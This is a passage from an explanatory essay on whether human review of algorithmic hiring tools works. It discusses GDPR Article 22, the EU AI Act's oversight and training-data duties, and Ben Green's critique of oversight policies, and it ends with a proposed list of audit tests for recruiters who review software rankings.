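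The SCHUFA ruling concerned credit, but the same reasoning could apply to a hiring vendor. An employer that interviews only people marked "recommended" draws strongly on that mark. Jobindex's recruiters seem to have found most of their contacts outside the recommender's list, so they would be a much weaker case. Cases between these two are harder to judge, and the ruling sets no percentage at which influence becomes strong.

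Meaningful human review before a decision can take the process outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the article's contract and consent exceptions, an applicant can ask for human review after the decision. Unlike a check of the ranked list, this later review lets the applicant supply a missing fact, but it helps only those who know that software assessed them and who ask for it.

### What the AI Act will require of reviewers and training data

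The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. A vendor can argue that a listed tool is not high-risk because it does only minor or preparatory work, but not if the tool profiles people, as a system that scores individuals on their suitability for a job normally will. An employer can't avoid the high-risk duties just by having a recruiter make the final decision.

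Those duties don't apply yet. The EU published amendments to the act on 24 July 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). The amendments moved the starting date for listed uses, including employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Systems on the market by the starting date generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, so some older hiring tools may stay outside them for longer.

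Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output. Article 26 requires the employer to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Awareness may not be enough. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals warned about a discriminatory system followed it no less than others followed a fair one. The act also doesn't specify how often a reviewer must catch errors, or whether she must see applicants below a cut-off. An employer could train its recruiters, give them an override button and still show them only the top of the list. Standards bodies, regulators and courts will have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight.

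The EU AI Act's data rules address the source of reviewer bias more directly. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to document where their training data came from and how they labelled them, and to state what the data are supposed to measure. Developers must also check for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. A developer who trains on shortlisting decisions would have to consider whether those decisions measure suitability or only recruiters' preferences.

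Accurate and representative records wouldn't be enough to satisfy that duty, because they can still contain unfair ratings. The act doesn't prescribe an outside measure to check the ratings against.

The act also addresses feedback loops by requiring systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This would cover a ranker that retrains on recruiters' responses to its own lists. Checking for racial bias requires data on race, which employers often lack or hesitate to use. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments extended the legal basis for processing data to detect bias.

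### The argument that review legitimises flawed tools

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues against relying on such rules. He examined 41 policies on the use of algorithms in government. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required human input to be meaningful. He argues that all of them depend on people to recognize and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests they can't do reliably.

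Second, Green argues that when a government adopts the policy anyway, having a reviewer reassures the public and makes a doubtful tool seem acceptable without fixing it. If the tool causes harm, its vendor and the agency that bought it can blame the official who approved the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

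For example, in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court relied partly on judges' discretion and said the score could not determine the sentence, but it didn't require proof that judges could recognise a bad score.

Under New York City's law, human involvement in hiring can remove the duty to audit a tool. An employer could add a recruiter's rating, give it slightly more weight than the software's score, and no longer need to publish an impact ratio, even if the recruiter's ratings barely vary. Wright and colleagues' survey doesn't establish how many of the 23 employers who said they were exempt had done anything like this.

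The hiring evidence only partly supports Green's first step. Reviewers in the Washington experiment mostly adopted biased recommendations, but recruiters at Jobindex contacted relatively more women than the software proposed. The second step is a causal claim, which is harder to test. Without a review requirement, employers might buy the same tools and let them reject people with no check. Showing that the requirement makes matters worse would take evidence that it leads employers to adopt harmful tools they would otherwise have refused, or to skip better safeguards. None of the hiring studies measured this.

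Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both to public approval before adopting the algorithm. Private employers have no equivalent public vote, but a regulator could require the same evidence before an employer presents human review as a safeguard.

### What review can offer

A reviewer can notice circumstances that a score leaves out. An employment gap may reflect an illness the candidate has recovered from, or a job title may mean something different in another country. Reuben Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, argues that human judgement is needed to treat each person's case on its own merits, since a model scores people by patterns in other cases. This is a reason to have a reviewer even when the model is more accurate on average.

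Recruiters who can consider context won't necessarily use it well. Cowgill found that screeners' ratings added nothing to the model's predictions, and some of the context a recruiter notices, such as a name or an accent, may lead her to discriminate.

Human review also lets applicants contest a result and makes someone accountable for it. Reviewers can provide both benefits even if they wouldn't rank the whole applicant pool better than the software does. A recruiter who handles 20 appeals can read each one closely and ask questions, which she couldn't do for 2,000 applications. But the appeal is useless if her employer won't let her change the outcome, and if it disciplines her for the tool's mistakes, she is blamed for a system she had little control over, as Elish describes.

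### A duty that regulators could test

Green's objection is strongest against a rule that an employer can satisfy just by naming a reviewer. A regulator could instead require the employer to show what the review changes:

1. The employer records the score, whether the reviewer saw it before deciding, whether she opened the application, and what she decided. It reports overrides by group, separating people she advanced despite a low score from those she rejected despite a high one.
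2. Reviewers have the authority and time to open applications below the cut-off and to search beyond the list. The records show how often they do so and whom they find.
3. Reviewers judge a random sample of applications, including low-scoring ones, without seeing the scores, so that the employer can measure deference.
4. An auditor calculates selection-rate ratios for the software's output, the reviewers' choices and the whole process. The calculations use the employer's real cut-off and separate different jobs.
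5. The employer adds invented applications with deliberately wrong scores. If reviewers rescue 18 of 20 underrated men but only eight of 20 equally good women, they are correcting the software unequally.
6. If the review fails these tests, the employer must change it or the tool, and can't cite the reviewer's approval as evidence of fairness in the meantime.

A high override rate shouldn't be a target, because reviewers could reach it by reversing scores at random and should seldom need to override a good tool. The sample without scores and the invented applications help show whether overrides improve decisions, but someone still has to judge which applicants are qualified. If the same recruiters make that judgment, they may build their own bias into the test.

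Small employers would also struggle to produce clear results. An employer would need more than 400 reviewed applications from each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between overriding 10 per cent of one group's scores and 5 per cent of another's. Vendors could combine records from several employers, provided they also reported each large employer separately. Otherwise, records from a company whose recruiters correct the tool fairly could mask those from a company whose recruiters approve whatever it recommends.
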